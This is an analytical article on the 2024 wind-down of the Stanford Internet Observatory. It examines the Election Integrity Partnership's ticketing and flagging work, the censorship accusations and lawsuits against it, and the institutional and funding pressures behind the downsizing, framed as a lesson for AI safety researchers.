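# The 2024 downsizing of the Stanford Internet Observatory as a warning for AI safety researchers

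## What the Observatory did and what ended in 2024

The Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO) is a research group that Alex Stamos, a former Silicon Valley cybersecurity executive, founded at Stanford University in June 2019 to study how people misuse the internet to cause harm. It became best known for tracking false claims about voting in US elections. Republican politicians and conservative activists called this work censorship, and lawsuits and congressional subpoenas followed. By mid-June 2024, Stamos and the research manager, Renée DiResta, had left, much of the remaining team had also left or been told to look for other jobs, and the group had stopped monitoring elections.

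AI safety researchers, who work to find and reduce serious harms from AI systems, have reason to study the case. Like the Observatory, they examine the products of large technology companies and share their findings with those companies and with governments.

### The research group

In 2020 SIO was part of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, under the professors Nate Persily and Dan Boneh. The Election Integrity Partnership's *EIP Final Report* lists Stamos as director, Elena Cryst as assistant director, DiResta as research manager and David Thiel as chief technology officer. Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation funded its operations. By 2024 its faculty sponsor was Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication who runs the separate Stanford Social Media Lab. The team then had eight people, according to *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*,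 the first report on the wind-down by the technology newsletter Platformer.

Trust and safety, the work of preventing fraud, child abuse, harassment and other misuse of online platforms, was one of four research areas listed by the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO). Lauren Coffey of Inside Higher Ed, cited in MDWiki's *Stanford Internet Observatory*, counted 15 white papers and 10 journal articles by 2024, including a 2021 report on the audio app Clubhouse that raised concerns about Chinese spying. In 2023 the group worked with the Wall Street Journal on a report about Instagram, and its child-safety researchers studied how abusers use social networks like it to exploit children. SIO also published the peer-reviewed Journal of Online Trust and Safety and ran an annual research conference and a consortium for teachers of the subject.

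Much of the Observatory's output concerned influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion, often through networks of fake accounts. DiResta puts the total at more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024 in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. That is far above Coffey's count, presumably because many of the analyses were short reports. The analyses covered networks linked to Russia, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and other states, and covert operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon.

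Usually a platform's staff detected a network, removed the accounts and gave the data to outside researchers. The platform could see login patterns and internet addresses that no outsider could, while SIO could follow the same operation across several sites. SIO's researchers examined whom the accounts had impersonated, how they had coordinated and whether anyone had paid attention. They often found that nobody had. In October 2022 Twitter released data on six networks, three tied to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the US midterm elections. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, and about 84 percent of those received no likes. SIO and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis of the data on November 1, 2022, five days after Elon Musk bought the company. DiResta writes that within months this kind of collaboration had become "radioactive".

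### The Election Integrity Partnership

The work that drew opposition to SIO was different because SIO did it in real time during an American election, and it dealt largely with what Americans were saying.

The Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) began with four students whom SIO had funded to do volunteer internships at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect election systems. No federal agency was responsible for monitoring and correcting false claims about voting, especially claims that began inside the United States. The students told SIO's leaders about this gap in the early summer of 2020. After consulting CISA and others, SIO formed the EIP on July 26, 100 days before the election, with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the social media analytics firm Graphika and the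 Digital Forensic Research Lab. The partnership was not a legal entity and ran on good-faith agreements. Its leaders advised later projects to reconsider this informal arrangement.

The Election Integrity Partnership's analysts were to look only for false or misleading statements about how and when to vote, content that might frighten people away from the polls, encouragement to commit fraud, and unsupported claims that the result was illegitimate. Statements about a candidate's character or record were outside their remit. According to the executive summary of *The Long Fuse*, the partnership's final report, 72 percent of tickets concerned the legitimacy of the election.

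Each ticket in the partnership's tracking system recorded a claim, the posts that carried it, the analysts' findings and any messages to or from outsiders. In a 2022 statement answering its critics, the Election Integrity Partnership said its own analysts had found 79 percent of incidents. The largest outside source was the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit with federal funding that gathered reports from state and local election officials. It accounted for 16 percent of tickets, according to a critical article in ADN America. Civil society groups such as Common Cause and the NAACP could also send tips. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, an office for countering foreign propaganda, sent 15 tips, and CISA sent none, by the partnership's account. The partnership invited both national party committees; the Democrats sent four reports and the Republicans never replied.

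The final report describes how one ticket was handled. On October 13, 2020, a civil society group submitted a Facebook post containing well-meant voting advice that was correct in only some states. A local election board had already responded, but people were still copying the text across Facebook. A first-tier analyst answered a standard set of questions, archived the post and found the same words on other platforms. A more senior analyst then tagged representatives of Facebook and Twitter so that each company could check the post against its own policies. A manager added the Center for Internet Security, which could warn election officials. A first-tier analyst monitored the ticket until the companies had responded, then closed it. The report does not include the two companies' decisions.

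People in the field call tagging a company in this way "flagging", which means telling a platform about a post that may break its rules. Representatives of Facebook, Google, Twitter, TikTok, Reddit and several other companies had accounts in the tracking system for this purpose. Analysts were not supposed to tag anyone if a post was within the partnership's remit but broke no published rule. A tagged platform chose whether to remove the post, label it, limit its spread or leave it alone. A federal appeals court later observed, in an opinion that Reason excerpted, that platforms took no detectable action in most instances.

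About 120 analysts, many of them students, worked in four-hour shifts. They logged 269 tickets in the two months to November 1 and another 240 over the next three days. DiResta (2026), in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, reports that by the end they had handled 639 tickets within the remit. The partners did not regard themselves as fact-checkers and looked first for someone else's verdict, but they found an outside fact-check for only about 42 percent of those tickets, a limitation they published themselves. For the rest, they relied on their own checks, such as tracing an image to its source, or accepted that nobody could yet settle the matter.

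In 2021, SIO took part in a related effort, the Virality Project, which tracked claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Stanford and the University of Washington were again among the institutions behind it. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Censorship Case Faces 5th Circuit Standing Queries* (2024) reported that the project later became a target of the same litigation. The earlier partnership returned for the 2022 midterms.

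### Accusations, subpoenas and lawsuits

The partnership had publicly described its methods in March 2021, and they drew little attention for more than a year. In 2022 the news site Just the News published documents that, according to NewsBusters' *Nothing to See Here!*, showed two federal departments working with four private groups to censor posts about the election. By 2023 this charge had grown into a broader theory of a "censorship-industrial complex", an alleged joint effort by government, universities, nonprofits and platforms to suppress lawful speech.

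The theory draws on a recognized legal problem called jawboning, which is informal government pressure on private companies to restrict speech. Jawboning can violate the First Amendment even if no official issues an order. Critics alleged that officials had used the researchers as go-betweens to send the platforms requests that would have been improper coming directly from an agency. Two lower courts accepted claims that the government had coerced the platforms, as the broadcaster Michigan Public (2024) reported, but the Supreme Court threw out their rulings in 2024. The separate suit against the researchers failed in 2026.

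In Congress, the charge came from Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, and the committee's Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government. They subpoenaed Stanford and other participants, obtained the tracking records and published a 104-page report. Conservative groups also sued SIO or its researchers three times, by Platformer's count.

Two lawsuits matter most. In *Missouri v. Biden*, later *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several individuals sued the federal government over its contacts with platforms. SIO was at first also a defendant but had left the case by June 2024, according to Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks*, a report by NPR. The Supreme Court rejected the suit for lack of standing, the requirement that people who sue show an injury that the defendant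 caused and a court can remedy. Six justices joined the ruling, Michigan Public reported. In *Hines v. Stamos*, America First Legal, an organization run by the former Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued the researchers directly on behalf of the activist Jill Hines and the publisher Jim Hoft, who were both also plaintiffs in the first case. The second case lasted more than three years, according to Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), a commentary firmly on the researchers' side. Only Hines appealed, according to DiResta's *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026).

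| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Stamos founds SIO | Election Integrity Partnership |
| July 26, 2020 | SIO and three partners form the EIP | Election Integrity Partnership |
| September to November 2020 | The EIP tracks claims about the presidential election | Election Integrity Partnership |
| March 2021 | The EIP publishes its final report | DiResta |
| 2022 | Critics accuse the EIP of censorship; it replies, and works on the midterms | Election Integrity Partnership |
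| 2023 | House subpoenas reach Stanford; America First Legal sues | DiResta; DiResta |
| July 4, 2023 | In *Missouri v. Biden*, Judge Terry Doughty restricts federal contacts with platforms | Techdirt |
| November 2023 | Stamos leaves as director; the House subcommittee publishes its report | Platformer; DiResta |
| June 2024 | DiResta leaves after Stanford does not renew her contract; news of the wind-down appears | Platformer; Michigan Public |
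| June 26, 2024 | The Supreme Court rejects *Murthy v. Missouri* for lack of standing | Michigan Public |
| July 11, 2024 | The Fifth Circuit appeals court hears arguments about standing in the Hines and Hoft suit | Bloomberg Law |
| July 2026 | Doughty dismisses *Hines v. Stamos* | DiResta |
| November 24, 2026 | The Fifth Circuit upholds the dismissal | Reason |

The Supreme Court ruled less than two weeks after NPR reported the departures, and the suit against the researchers themselves continued for another 29 months. Whatever the rulings did for the researchers' reputations, they came too late to affect the 2024 staffing decisions.

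### What stopped and what continued

The clearest loss was the rapid-response election work. In the weeks before the June 2024 reports, the partnership announced on its website that it "will not be working on the 2024 or future elections". Platformer's sources also said that the lab would stop researching elections.

SIO also lost most of its eight-person team. Stamos and DiResta left SIO, though Stamos stayed at Stanford as a lecturer, and a third staff member's contract expired that June. Others had been told to look for work elsewhere, and Platformer reported that some might find new jobs at Stanford. No source gives a final count of how many left the university.

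Stanford disputed that it was dismantling the Observatory. In an undated update, evidently from the same summer, the Observatory said it would continue under Hancock, in line with his research agenda. It said its work on child safety and other online harms would go on, as would the journal, the research conference and the teaching consortium. The journal was more secure than the rest because it had a separate grant from the Omidyar Network.

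The update also promised further work on "psychological and media research questions" about misinformation around the 2024 election. This seems to conflict with Platformer's report that election research was over, but the two can be reconciled. A professor can study why people believe a false claim about voting, and publish a year later, without running a tip line or tagging a platform's staff on election night. The tip line and tagging work had drawn the subpoenas, and that work ended.

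It is hard to establish how much still operates under the SIO name in late 2026. DiResta now writes that SIO "was shut down", and Techdirt that it "effectively shut down". Both have taken sides in the dispute, and neither discusses the child-safety research, the journal or the conference. Stanford's 2024 update describes the university's plans but doesn't show that it carried them out. The accounts agree on who left, and nothing in them suggests that the live election monitoring ever resumed.

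## The censorship charge against the work records and the court rulings

### What the critics allege

In his opening statement at the House Judiciary Committee's hearing *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2025), Jordan credited the journalist Michael Shellenberger with coining the phrase. Shellenberger and fellow journalist Matt Taibbi had publicized the idea through the Twitter Files, a series of reports on internal documents that Musk opened to chosen writers after he bought Twitter. Taibbi told a House committee in March 2023 that Twitter, Facebook and Google had built a formal system for receiving moderation requests from federal agencies. InfluenceWatch's *The Twitter Files* quotes his testimony that for every agency there were perhaps 20 "quasi-private entities" doing the same, including Stanford's election project.

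Critics can charge that researchers acted as go-betweens without proving that anyone gave a secret order. The First Amendment restrains governments but leaves a private company free to delete what it likes, so an official who wants a citizen's lawful post removed has a reason not to ask the company directly. SIO set up the EIP to fill a gap that federal agencies had left open partly because of the First Amendment, which helps the critics' case.

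The best-known document in the November 2023 staff report from Jordan's subcommittee is a July 2020 email in which a member of the Election Integrity Partnership wrote that the partnership had been set up "at the request of DHS/CISA", as reported by The Maine Wire, a conservative news site. Fox News described what appears to be the same email, dated July 31 and sent by a top director at the Atlantic Council's lab. The partnership's final report gives a different order of events, with a first discussion on June 23 and then a meeting on July 9 to present the concept to CISA. Shellenberger (2023) testified that CISA had created the partnership. By June 2024 he was less definite, writing in *Victory! Stanford Shuts Down Censorship Operation* that accounts varied on whether DHS had asked SIO to lead the effort or Stamos had proposed it.

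CISA discussed the partnership with SIO before the launch, whoever had the idea. Jordan was accurate in his milder statement that SIO "worked directly with the Department of Homeland Security", which *A Rare Win for Free Speech?* repeated (Taibbi, 2024). The Maine Wire wrongly claimed that federal employees operated the partnership; the analysts were students, staff and researchers from the four partner organizations.

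Individual tickets support the critics' case better than the emails do. RealClearInvestigations (2023) described one from October 2, 2020, about a tweet on voting machines. An election official had complained that the tweet was false, but conceded that old machines "do have issues" and objected mainly to the exaggeration. CISA then asked whether Twitter had taken the tweet down, and Twitter had. CISA may have sent the partnership no tips, as the partnership maintains, but in this case it followed up on someone else's. The ticket doesn't show whose message Twitter acted on, because the Center for Internet Security, which relayed officials' complaints, also reported posts to platforms itself. It still supports the critics, because a federal agency took an interest in the removal of a tweet that an official considered mainly exaggerated.

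### How often platforms acted

Analysts tagged an outside organization in 363 of the partnership's 639 tickets. Some of those organizations were election bodies or civil society groups, so fewer than 363 tickets may have gone to a platform. Analysts tagged Twitter in 220 tickets, Facebook in 158, Google in 46 and TikTok in 40. The four companies responded to between 76 and 90 percent of the tickets in which they were tagged, though a response meant only that the company confirmed it was looking into the matter.

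On December 7, 2020, the partnership used a program it had written to visit 4,832 links from its tickets and see how Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok had responded. The program found no visible action on 65 percent of the links. Platforms had labeled 21 percent, and Twitter had hidden another 1 percent behind a warning that readers could click through. The remaining 13 percent, or about 630 links, were gone. TikTok was the most responsive, with 64 percent of its reported links gone.

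These figures have errors in both directions. Users may have deleted some of the missing posts themselves, but the program could not detect whether a platform had quietly reduced a post's distribution. The links were also only examples, so a company that agreed with a ticket could have acted on copies that the analysts never listed. The partnership also wrote that it had "helped to strengthen platform standards" on election misinformation, partly by publishing comparisons of the companies' policies. A stricter policy can affect far more posts than any list of links, and that effect cannot be measured from the tickets.

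Some ordinary political speech did disappear from the platforms, whether or not the platforms removed it. DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, writes that the removed content was "almost entirely" threats of violence, phishing and fake official accounts. The partnership's published figures don't support that. Phishing and fake official accounts had the highest removal rates, but both were rare, with only nine tickets about phishing. About half of the links with unfounded claims about rejected ballots were also gone. Many people who share such claims believe them, and expressing a false belief about ballot counting is generally lawful.

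Most platform actions were labels, however, and the two sides disagree about whether labeling is censorship. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, included among its examples from the House report a tweet that Twitter had marked as disputed and possibly misleading but left visible. DiResta regards labels as counterspeech, which answers a claim instead of removing it. The critics' broader definition covers about 1,700 of the 4,832 links, while counting only removals gives about 630 at most.

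### Where the "22 million" came from

Both numbers are far below the millions in the public accusation. According to DiResta, Mike Benz, a former Trump administration official who runs a site called the Foundation for Freedom Online, began claiming in late 2022 that the partnership had got 22 million tweets censored. America First Legal worded its lawsuit announcement more carefully, saying that the researchers had "surveilled" 859 million posts and "tracked" 22 million as misinformation. Its complaint, however, alleged "on information and belief" that the censorship reached millions of posts. Lawyers use that phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet show from direct knowledge.

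Both large numbers come from the partnership's final report, in a chapter on who had spread the most popular rumors. Researchers at the partnership had collected public tweets from August 15 to December 12, 2020, using search terms as broad as "vote" and "ballots". That gave them 859 million. After the live monitoring ended on November 30, they chose 153 incidents, mostly ones that had spread widely, and searched the collection for related tweets in three ways:

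- Tweets that analysts had recorded in tickets, with their retweets, quotations and replies, came to 5,888,771.
- Tweets containing a web link from a ticket added 1,094,115.
- Keyword searches for each incident added 14,914,478.

The sum is 21,897,364, which is the source of the "22 million" figure. About two-thirds came from keyword searches, which would also have caught people mocking or correcting a rumor. The researchers built this set to study how rumors had spread, not to give Twitter a list.

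| Count | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets collected | 859 million | Public tweets containing election-related terms |
| Tweets matched to rumors | 21,897,364 | Tweets related to 153 incidents, for study after the election |
| Links in tickets | 4,832 | Individual items that analysts recorded on five platforms |
| Links with visible action | About 1,700 | Labels, warnings and missing posts, as of December 7, 2020 |
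| Links gone | About 630 | Removals by platforms, plus any deletions by users |

Nobody has produced evidence that the partnership caused the removal of millions of posts. The count of 630 links may understate the full effect, since deleting a tweet also deletes its plain retweets, but that doesn't justify the 22 million figure. Even the 5.9 million tweets most closely tied to the tickets include replies and quotations, which remain when the original is deleted, and material from tickets that never reached a platform.

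The mistake was still being repeated in August 2026, when Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, wrote that the partnership had "tracked nearly half a million Tweets" about leaked video calls among left-wing activists. As DiResta pointed out, the exact number, 475,581, is from the same study of how rumors spread, where it measures how popular the story was.

### The State Department's tips

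More broadly, Rogers accused the Global Engagement Center, which had a foreign mandate, of using the EIP to target domestic speech. She wrote that the partnership had "functioned as a government censorship-by-proxy operation". Her evidence came from tickets that Jordan's subcommittee had already published in 2023.

DiResta helped lead the partnership and was a defendant in the resulting litigation, so she has a stake in her analysis of those tickets, but the tickets are public and others can check it. By her count, 13 of the center's 15 tips named a foreign state outlet or proxy, such as the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik. The partnership's analysts raised nine of the 15 with platforms. By her reading, none of the tips included a request to remove anything. The House staff had called the center one of the organizations that analysts tagged most often. It ranked seventh on the partnership's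 chart, and DiResta puts its share at 2.5 percent of tickets.

Her count is good evidence against the claim that students simply passed on posts that officials submitted. If the center had been giving orders, analysts would hardly have ignored 40 percent of them.

The tip about the activists' video calls is harder to dismiss. The official who sent it said he or she had found the tweets while looking for foreign amplification, but could not investigate further because Americans might be involved. The official also said foreign media were likely to pick up the story, and three days later reported that Sputnik had done so. DiResta takes this as proof of a foreign focus. But the official was also giving a private group domestic political material that the official's own office was not allowed to examine. RealClearInvestigations found a similar note on a tip about an Instagram video that supposedly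 showed a poll worker altering ballots. These two tickets show how the arrangement could pass a matter that officials were legally barred from investigating to a private group, without anyone intending to evade the law, though they are not enough to establish that there was a censorship program.

The accusation is also politically odd because the 2020 monitoring took place under the first Trump administration, not Biden's. DiResta writes that lawyers in Trump's State Department had approved the center's participation.

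### *Missouri v. Biden* and *Murthy v. Missouri*

The first of the two main lawsuits was largely about government officials contacting platforms directly. Jordan's favorite example is an email a White House aide sent Twitter on the third day of the Biden administration, asking the company to get moving on removing a tweet by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. "ASAP". Researchers had no part in that exchange, so a court could find such pressure unlawful without ruling on the EIP.

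On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty of the federal district court in Louisiana granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a case is decided. He wrote that the case "arguably involves" the most massive attack on free speech in the country's history. The order placed ten prohibitions on federal officials and also covered their dealings with SIO. In explaining it, Doughty wrote that DiResta had said the partnership was designed to "get around" legal limits, including First Amendment questions. DiResta denies saying this.

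The Fifth Circuit appeals court scaled back the order in September 2023. According to Techdirt's *5th Circuit Cleans Up District Court’s Silly Jawboning Ruling* (2023), the judges threw out nine of the order's ten prohibitions and narrowed the other to a ban on coercing the platforms. They kept it in force against the White House, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the FBI, but lifted it from CISA and the State Department. They also removed the restrictions involving SIO. In October 2023, the same judges revised their opinion and put CISA back under the order. At that point, critics had some reason to think the courts were taking their side.

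The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. It did not rule on whether federal officials had violated the First Amendment, and SIO was not a defendant. The plaintiffs had failed to establish traceability, the link between a plaintiff's injury and the defendant's conduct. Because they wanted to stop future pressure, they had to show that a particular official was likely to cause a platform to restrict them again. This was difficult because platforms had their own policies and their own reasons for enforcing them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, also remarked that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous".

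Samuel Alito, one of three justices who dissented, argued that Jill Hines, one of the plaintiffs, had standing and would probably win her claim against White House officials. The majority sent the case back to the lower courts. DiResta notes that on its first day in January 2025, the second Trump administration issued an executive order that treated federal censorship as an established fact. Until then, the government had been defending itself against that claim.

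### *Hines v. Stamos*

Hines was also the lead plaintiff in the suit that America First Legal filed against the researchers in May 2023. It challenged the partnership's own conduct. In December 2024 Doughty allowed discovery on whether his court had jurisdiction. America First Legal called the ruling "a critical step forward" and listed its allegations, including that the researchers had got Louisiana citizens censored and had assigned analysts to follow claims arising there.

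The analysts had indeed divided up the country by state, but the lawyers did not find the link they needed between their clients' injuries and the researchers.

Hines based her claim on the timing of two events in September 2020, which she argued was no coincidence, according to the Fifth Circuit opinion reproduced in Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026). On September 8, the Democratic National Committee sent the partnership more than 200 web pages and social media posts, including a post in which Hines urged her followers to lobby for an end to the COVID-19 public health emergency. On September 9, Facebook removed a different post from her page, one that linked to an article called *Masks Don't Work*, and reduced the page's distribution.

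The partnership's records suggested otherwise. An analyst had marked Hines's material as outside the project's remit because it had nothing to do with the election. Stanford's lawyers produced the documents that mentioned her, and none was a message to Facebook. Facebook never acted on the post that the Democrats had submitted. It cited its own rules for the post it did remove, and Hines did not dispute that those rules applied. Facebook had labeled about 50 million COVID-19 items in April 2020 alone, three months before the partnership existed.

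Doughty, who had given the censorship theory its greatest legal success three years earlier, dismissed the suit on July 1, 2026. He contrasted Hines's situation with *O'Handley*, an earlier case in which a California elections office had flagged posts to Twitter. "Here, no one placed anything on Facebook's radar," he wrote, in a passage that Techdirt reproduced. DiResta quotes his conclusion that discovery had confirmed there was no factual basis for saying the researchers had coerced any platform into censoring the plaintiffs.

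Jim Hoft, the other plaintiff, had more evidence to cite. Nineteen tickets contained material from his site, The Gateway Pundit, and analysts had flagged some of it to platforms. But in one case Facebook had labeled the post hours before the flag arrived, and in others the platforms reviewed the material and found that it broke no rule. Twitter suspended Hoft's account in February 2021, months after the election monitoring had ended, and the lawyers found nothing connecting the suspension to the researchers. These details come from DiResta's summary of Doughty's opinion. Because Hoft did not appeal, no higher court examined them.

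On November 24, 2026, three Fifth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal of Hines's claims against Stanford and Stamos. The judges were appointed by Presidents Reagan, George W. Bush and Trump, so partisan sympathy for the researchers is unlikely to explain the result. They held that timing alone was not enough to trace her injury to the defendants. Her lawyers suggested that Slack or Zoom messages might contain the missing evidence, but they had never asked the district court to order Stanford to produce those messages. The judges replied that a "mere possibility of undiscovered communications" is not evidence.

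### What a ruling on standing leaves undecided

DiResta writes that the censorship theory has "lost in every court that has examined the evidence". That is close to right for outcomes since 2024, but the courts answered a narrower question than the one the public has been debating. The Fifth Circuit decided that Hines had not traced her injury to Stanford or Stamos. It did not decide whether a private group that accepts tips from officials and then flags posts can become an arm of the government, or how much official involvement that would take. The dismissal was without prejudice, so it did not finally decide the merits of her claims, and the opinion sets no precedent because it is unpublished.

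The critics' best reply is that no court has approved the arrangement. They can also argue that a person whose post a platform quietly removes will seldom know whom to blame, so the standing rules protect the indirect pressure they are complaining about. The Trump administration's Justice Department also settled *Daily Wire v. State Department*, another suit over the government's role, but a settlement by officials who already agree with the plaintiffs is weak evidence that the plaintiffs were right.

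In the researchers' defense, Techdirt argues that academics are not the government and cannot violate anyone's First Amendment rights, and that their research is itself protected speech. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on Jordan's committee, argued at the 2025 hearing that platforms are private speakers and, like newspapers, are free to exclude what breaks their rules. Both arguments hold when a researcher reports a post on his or her own judgment and the company decides for itself how to respond. They are less conclusive if officials chose the post and the company felt that it could not refuse.

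The reply is weaker as a defense of the original accusation. Critics had promised that discovery would reveal mass censorship, but Hines's lawyers got discovery and could not connect the researchers to the removal of a single post. Hines and Hoft could not show the sequence of events a plaintiff would need to prove to win on the remaining legal question: an official sent a post to the partnership, analysts then flagged it, and a platform removed it because of the flag and against its own judgment.

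## Why the Observatory shrank and how researchers were affected

The Observatory had lost most of its staff long before the researchers won in court. Stanford and its former employees disagree about why.

### Competing explanations

Stanford said in 2024 that it "has not shut down or dismantled SIO as a result of outside pressure". In the same update, the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO) said that its founding grants would soon run out, that it was looking for new support, and that Stamos had stepped back for personal reasons. But it also expressed deep concern about lawsuits and congressional investigations that "chill freedom of inquiry" at Stanford and elsewhere.

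Stanford denied that pressure had made it close the Observatory, but it didn't say whether pressure had discouraged donors or influenced which projects it kept.

Unnamed sources gave reporters a less flattering account. Platformer reported that Stanford had spent millions of dollars defending its staff and students, and inferred that the university had come to consider the lab more trouble than it was worth. One source told the Washington Post that two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries had cost Stanford millions in legal fees, according to an extract in *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024). According to NPR, the Post also reported that the Observatory had struggled to raise money in an increasingly hostile climate.

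DiResta's account has changed in emphasis. In June 2024 she and Stamos called the attacks politically motivated and thanked Stanford for defending their work. That September she told AFP, in *US disinformation researcher laments 'incredible witch hunt'* (Chopra and Pigman, 2024), that Stanford had decided to stop rapid-response election research and that many contracts "weren't renewed for funding reasons". In July 2026 she wrote, "I lost my job because of these attacks." The last two statements can both be true if the attacks caused the lack of funds. She also had more freedom to speak by 2026. In 2024 she and Stanford were co-defendants in a live case. By July 2026 the judge had just dismissed it, and the paperback of her book on the subject was about to appear.

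None of these witnesses is both well informed and disinterested. Stanford's administrators knew the budget and decided on the contracts, but admitting that they had yielded to pressure would have embarrassed the university and might have invited more pressure. DiResta knew what the investigations had demanded of the staff and what Stanford told her about her contract, but may not have known what administrators said to one another. Stamos ran the Observatory until November 2023, but the joint statement contains no explanation of his departure. Platformer's sources knew that staff had been told to look for other jobs, and may have been staff themselves. Jordan, who greeted the news with "Free speech wins again!", had reason to claim credit and no evident knowledge of Stanford's finances.

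A federal judge has since adopted the critics' version of events in a case about visas. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge James Boasberg wrote that the Observatory lost its funding and leadership "under the weight of" the House inquiry, document demands and private lawsuits. His source was the Washington Post article. The passage is background, and nobody in the case had to prove it.

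The two explanations are compatible. Founding grants run out at every research group, but that doesn't explain why nobody replaced the Observatory's. Legal bills and bad publicity made it more expensive for Stanford to keep and, if the Post's reporting is right, harder to fund. The choice of what to cut also suggests that pressure mattered, because Stanford promised to continue the child-safety work and the journal, while the election monitoring that had drawn the subpoenas ended. That choice could also have an innocent explanation, since Stamos had left and the remaining work suited Hancock's research interests. Pressure was probably a substantial cause of the downsizing. Establishing whether the Observatory would otherwise have kept its staff would require the budgets, grant applications and internal emails from the period.

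### How the pressure worked

Jordan's committee first sent a letter, then subpoenaed the Observatory's emails with the executive branch and technology platforms. Staff had to find and hand over a large volume of material, and several sat for private interviews that lasted hours. DiResta told Chopra and Pigman that she had seen a figure of about 91 subpoenas from the committee. She feared that poorer institutions would comply as quickly as possible because they could not afford to resist.

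The investigators also asked for documents involving undergraduates and graduate students. According to Platformer, they published students' names and leaked selected fragments of documents to friendly news outlets. DiResta said that students were harassed and had their private information posted online. The partnership had relied on students for much of its monitoring, so threats against them also made it harder to staff a similar project.

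Being sued limited what the researchers could say in their own defense. When Judge Doughty attributed a damaging quotation to DiResta in July 2023, she believed it was false but felt she couldn't contradict him publicly because he was hearing the case against her. She spent the Fourth of July holiday dealing with hostile coverage and threats. She writes that Stanford paid for the legal defense but did not want to fight "in the court of public opinion".

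Platformer counted three lawsuits alleging illegal collusion with the government but did not name them. Two are *Missouri v. Biden* and *Hines v. Stamos*. The third is probably *Dressen v. Flaherty*, in which people who had posted about COVID-19 vaccines sued federal officials and Stanford. That would fit the Post's count of two ongoing suits, since the researchers were no longer defendants in the Missouri case by June 2024. GeekWire reported that the activist group Project Veritas also sued Stanford and the University of Washington in 2021 over a blog post, and that a judge dismissed the case the next year. That suit fits Platformer's description less well because it was about defamation.

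Stanford has done well in all four cases. According to law professor Eric Goldman's *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)*, a magistrate judge in Texas dismissed *Dressen* in December 2025, subject to review by a more senior judge. The magistrate found no substantive allegation that Stanford had caused a platform to depart from its own misinformation policies. But the ruling came 18 months after the staff losses, and defendants have to pay lawyers even when the claim is weak. Ben Shultz, whose organization works to protect researchers in the United States, makes the same point about Europe in HIIG's *Defending Europe’s disinformation researchers* (2025). He writes that a French researcher who had spoken publicly about foreign influence networks won a defamation case but still lost time and money.

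### Why the University of Washington continued

The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public had been Stanford's main partner in the election work and faced many of the same attacks. Its co-founder, Professor Kate Starbird, was a defendant in *Hines v. Stamos*. *A Battle for Better Information* (Starbird, 2023) describes false rumors, harassment, congressional investigations and physical threats. Her team lost time defending itself, and for a while its members went quiet on social media and turned down interviews.

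But the University of Washington team kept its rapid research program going and prepared to cover the 2024 election. When the news about Stanford broke, KUOW's *UW will continue disinformation research as Stanford program falters* reported that the team would continue its work.

The most visible difference was staffing. Starbird was a professor at a center with other faculty, postdoctoral researchers and dozens of students. The Observatory depended on a small professional staff, and its founder had left as director. Some of the staff were on contracts that Stanford could let expire, which is much easier for a university than ending a professor's line of research. The Observatory's founding grants were also running out at a bad time.

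The kind of work each group did may also have mattered. Starbird wrote that her group had mainly produced public threads and articles about false claims, while other parts of the partnership dealt with election officials and platforms. A team can keep publishing its findings even if it doesn't report posts to anyone.

The University of Washington's program survived subpoenas, a lawsuit and threats, so such pressures don't always end a research program. They may still have mattered at Stanford, because the two groups differed in several ways. Washington's survival also depended partly on Starbird's willingness to continue. *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (Dean Jackson, 2024) quotes her telling the House committee that she would no longer be doing the work if she had children.

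### Funders and host institutions

Jackson, a fellow at the website Tech Policy Press, had earlier written about fears that donors would abandon the field. In the days after Platformer's report, he interviewed researchers and funders, who told him that private foundations had proved more reliable than expected. They said the weak point was the universities, which were avoiding risk and declining to raise money for the work.

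Some academics had decided not to publish finished research after their universities warned them that it might not pay their legal costs if they were sued. Jackson estimated that only about a dozen prominent researchers had been sued, but those cases evidently deterred others too.

If Jackson is right, a lab can run short of money even when donors are still willing to give, because its university has stopped asking them. Stanford's explanation that grants were expiring and its critics' charge that it surrendered could then both be true. It is less certain that this happened at Stanford, which said it was still seeking support. Jackson still puts most of the blame on the university, writing that it "apparently decided" the Observatory was not worth saving in its current form, but he cites no one who took part in the decision. He doesn't name his interviewees or say how many there were, and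 DiResta sits on the website's board, although its editors say she had no role in the article.

According to Jackson, government money was less dependable than private money. In 2023 the National Institutes of Health shelved a $150 million plan to fund studies of health communication, and some people blamed political pressure. The National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds, stopped supporting the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk. Foundations set up a fund to give researchers free legal advice. Most of those who contacted it wanted help with threats of legal action, and a smaller number needed lawyers for lawsuits.

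### How far the chill spread

A chilling effect is hard to measure because researchers who quietly drop a topic leave no record of doing so. Techdirt wrote that many researchers cut back or changed jobs during the *Hines* case, but gave no count. But in Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ as misinformation research comes under attack*, academics said they were continuing their studies, despite a Washington Post headline that described the field as "buckling".

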